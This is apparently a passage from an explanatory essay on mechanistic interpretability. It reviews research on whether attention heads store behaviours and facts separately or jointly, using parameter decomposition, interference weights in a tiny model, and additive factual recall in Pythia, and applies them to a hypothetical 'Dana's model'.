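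In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tested directly whether heads are the right units for describing an attention layer. They trained a substitute for one attention layer of an 18-layer language model. The substitute has 100,000 features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature detects something at one token and writes a fixed vector to other tokens. Each has its own weighted mixture of the heads' attention patterns, which determines where it writes.

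They then trained a restricted version in which every feature had to use the attention pattern of a single head. To reproduce the layer with the same error, this version usually needed two to four times as many active features. Its features were also harder for the researchers to interpret and more often connected tokens that seemed unrelated.

If each head did its own separate jobs, restricting each feature to one head should have worsened the fit only slightly. The fit was likely to worsen somewhat anyway, since a more flexible substitute can always fit at least as well. Mixing heads would also help if several heads did nearly the same job with slightly different attention patterns, because one feature could then cover them all. The comparison is therefore evidence against assigning each feature to one head, but it does not distinguish joint storage from heads that are imperfect copies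 of one another.

Features may even extend across layers. When Jermyn and colleagues described the heads of two layers with one shared set of features, they needed about half as many active features as with a separate set for each layer. They ask readers to treat all these results as preliminary, like experiments a colleague describes at a lab meeting.

### One attention rule in several heads

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, by researchers at the company Goodfire and elsewhere, gives a more detailed analysis. It studies a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters using parameter decomposition, which splits each weight matrix into simple matrices of the form u vᵀ. Each of these takes the dot product of its input with a direction v and outputs a direction u scaled by the result.

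Many different sets of pieces add up to the same matrix, so the method looks for a set in which only a few pieces matter for any given input. Removing any combination of the other pieces has to leave the model's output almost unchanged, even when an adversarial search picks the combination that does the most damage. The query matrix contains the queries of all the heads in a layer side by side, so a piece can lie in one head or extend over all of them.

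Most query and key pieces have nonzero weights in every head, but this is only weak evidence that the heads share computation. The researchers therefore traced one behaviour, attention to the previous token, in the attention layer they studied most closely. Head 1 put about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and several other heads also attended to it, but less strongly.

The researchers started with the largest query piece and the largest key piece, which mattered on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. Both had their largest weights in head 1 and substantial weights in other heads. The researchers calculated from the weights how much this pair raises the attention score at each distance between two tokens. The effect was strong at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones, both in head 1 and in other heads. When they removed the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply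 in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query piece made no visible difference.

The researchers next asked whether these heads carry the same information from the previous token. Each head's value-output matrix can read from and write to only small subspaces of the residual stream. For every two heads, the researchers measured how similar their read subspaces were and how similar their write subspaces were, giving more weight to directions in which real data vary more. They compared the results with those for random matrices weighted in the same way. The overlap was about the same as for random matrices, or slightly lower for the read subspaces and slightly higher for the write subspaces. The differences were small, but they suggest that the heads carry mostly different information, perhaps because one head cannot carry all of it.

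This counts against the heads being copies, since copies would read from similar subspaces. It is weaker evidence that the heads compute anything jointly. Heads in the same layer compute attention without using one another's results, so removing the shared piece deletes part of each head's own weights. Heads that each followed the same rule separately would produce the same pattern. The method would also tend to combine their weights into one piece, because it favours descriptions with few active pieces and this rule is active on almost every token.

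The heads also share a second rule, which makes them attend to earlier punctuation, line breaks and similar boundaries. It uses the same query piece with a different key piece, which matters on 16% of tokens. Head 4 attends to boundaries many tokens back, heads 0 and 5 attend to boundaries only a few tokens back, and head 2 attends only slightly, to very recent ones. Head 1 also follows this rule, so heads can share a rule even when they each follow several.

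Both rules concern where heads attend, so they are of limited use for Dana's question. In a model with later layers, a head's output can also affect the prediction in ways that do not appear in its own logits. The overlap measurements therefore do not show whether any single head could have produced the right next token.

### Large entries that do not help

Even a one-layer model does not necessarily use a large entry in a table. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studied a model with four heads and an MLP layer. The model has no normalisation, so its logits are an exact sum of contributions from the skip term, the heads and the MLP.

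This model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, in which the token "IN" is followed by "E". Given "IN", the skip term scores "Mrs" highest, the heads together score "ely" highest, and the MLP scores "ATION" highest. The model still predicts "E" because it scores fairly high in all three. This is the joint pattern in a trained model, but it concerns the four heads as a group and does not show what each one contributes.

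To see where the odd favourites come from, Turner and colleagues expanded the model into tables that link tokens, positions, MLP features and next tokens, including a skip-trigram table for each head. Together the tables have about 331 million entries, but the model has only 2.9 million parameters, so training cannot set each entry separately. For example, one head's value-output table for 4,096 tokens has about 16.8 million entries. The head has only 2 × 256 × 64 = 32,768 value-output weights, one for every 512 entries, and the table otherwise depends on embeddings shared with the rest of the model. Any change that improves a useful entry will change many others.

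Turner and colleagues call an entry interference if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions. They measured how much each entry changes the predicted probabilities (its effectiveness) and, for a sample of entries, how much the error rises when they remove the entry (its helpfulness). In the skip term, the largest entry for "IN" favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so any effect this entry has makes the prediction worse. Its effect is only about a thousandth of that of the most effective entries for "IN", because other parts of the model lower the score of "utions" by much more than this entry raises it. When they ranked the entries for "IN" by effectiveness instead of size, "E" rose to second place, behind "T".

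The same problem occurs in the tables for the heads. Elhage and colleagues found their examples of skip-trigrams by searching for the largest entries, but size alone does not show that an entry is part of what the model has learned. Many of their examples do make obvious sense, and Turner and colleagues also found cases in which the largest entries were useful, such as an MLP feature for Chinese text. Interference is also a reason to expect a head to do badly alone, since removing the other components removes whatever was outweighing its errors.

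Removing the least effective 70% of entries raised the error by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. The removed entries come from every part of the model, and a head that loses most of its table can still be essential because of the entries that remain. This result therefore doesn't support Dana's argument from pruning.

In a random sample of 7,765 of the remaining entries, 47.6% were helpful on average. A single entry typically improved the prediction for some tokens and worsened it for others, so these entries do not form a simple list of memories either.

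### Facts assembled from several contributions

In larger models, the best evidence about heads and facts still comes from Chughtai and colleagues, who studied prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". They worked mainly with Pythia-2.8B and used 106 prompts covering ten relations, such as the sport a person plays or the capital of a country. They call a computation additive if several components each raise the correct answer's logit, differ clearly in which other tokens they raise, and reinforce one another on the correct answer.

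Their example is a model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 to the score for "yes" if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and "no" always scores 1.5. For 12, "yes" scores 2, so the model answers "yes". For 8, "yes" scores only 1, so it answers "no". If we remove either circuit, "yes" can never score more than 1, and the model answers "no" to everything. It then gets every multiple of 6 wrong, as joint storage without slack predicts, but its accuracy over all whole numbers would fall only from 100% to about 83% because "no" is usually right.

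To sort the heads into types, Chughtai and colleagues split each head's contribution to the correct answer by the tokens it came from. They called a head a subject head if the part from the subject (the Colosseum) was on average more than ten times the part from the relation (is in the country of), and a relation head if the ratio was reversed. They called the remaining heads mixed.

Subject heads come closest to Dana's independent heads. Some raise the correct answer clearly more than any of the alternatives that Chughtai and colleagues checked, and one extracts "basketball" but no other sport. But these heads also raise answers to questions the prompt didn't ask. If the prompt asks which country Michael Jordan is from, a subject head still raises "basketball", and other components have to outweigh this wrong answer.

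Relation heads have the opposite limitation, raising many answers of the right kind, such as a range of countries, almost regardless of the subject. The MLP layers do much the same at the last token. Mixed heads combine both kinds of contribution. This account fits the model's final ranking for the Colosseum, which puts Italy first, followed by Albania, a country unrelated to the Colosseum, and then Rome, which is connected with the Colosseum but is not a country.

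Chughtai and colleagues suggest two reasons why training might favour such sums. Combining several simple circuits may be easier than building one that works through the problem in steps. Small scores for wrong answers also add little to the loss, because softmax turns a large lead in logits into a probability close to 1.

Chughtai and colleagues' definition of additive recall allows one head to give the right answer alone, as long as others add different evidence, so calling recall additive does not by itself establish joint storage. The finding that most of the mechanisms fail alone is separate from this definition. They also did not measure how much each mechanism matters, and they describe the boundaries between their head types as somewhat arbitrary.

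Earlier research that Chughtai and colleagues build on found that MLP layers look up many facts about the subject before the heads at the last token act. A subject head then extracts some of those facts. Even if the head gave the right answer alone, much of the memory would be in the MLP layers, which is another difference from Dana's model.

Later work suggests that the role of single heads varies from one relation to another. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) describes classifiers trained on each head's contribution from each token. A relation's specificity, estimated from its range of possible answers, predicted how concentrated its features were in individual heads. A concentrated signal for a relation such as "capital of" would not determine which capital the model should name, so this result does not test whether one head's contribution is enough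 to produce the answer.

### What a head's table leaves open

A readable table is compatible with both separate and joint storage. Multiplying out the matrices produces a table for any head, even one with random weights. If the entries make sense, the head has learned something. But the head gives the right answer alone only if the correct token has the highest of all the head's logits for that input, and a large positive entry for that token doesn't guarantee this.

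Training does not even determine which token a head scores highest, because two heads can add opposite constants to a token's score that cancel in the sum, like the +6 and −6 for answer K in the discussion of ablation. If a head's input vectors share a component, the head can add such a constant whichever token it attends to. Weight decay discourages large constants, but a small one can still change which token the head scores highest.

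If two heads have the same attention pattern, the ambiguity is greater still. Any part of one head's value-output table can then move to the other without changing the model's output, as long as the other head's weights can represent it. Elhage and colleagues point out that an entry may be zero because another head attends to the same token and makes that contribution instead. Two models with identical predictions can therefore have heads with very different tables, and the heads may predict correctly on their own in only one of the models.

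In Dana's model, the weights give 75 lists of five logits, one for each of the three heads on each of the 25 pairs. The largest entry in each list is the prediction that the head makes alone, apart from the skip term, so reading the weights would not independently check solo accuracy. But the tables could explain the failures Dana saw. A head may attend to the wrong token of the pair, or it may attend to a useful token whose list gives another answer the highest score. In the second case, the head may still contribute to the right answer, which another head or the skip term then raises to the highest score.
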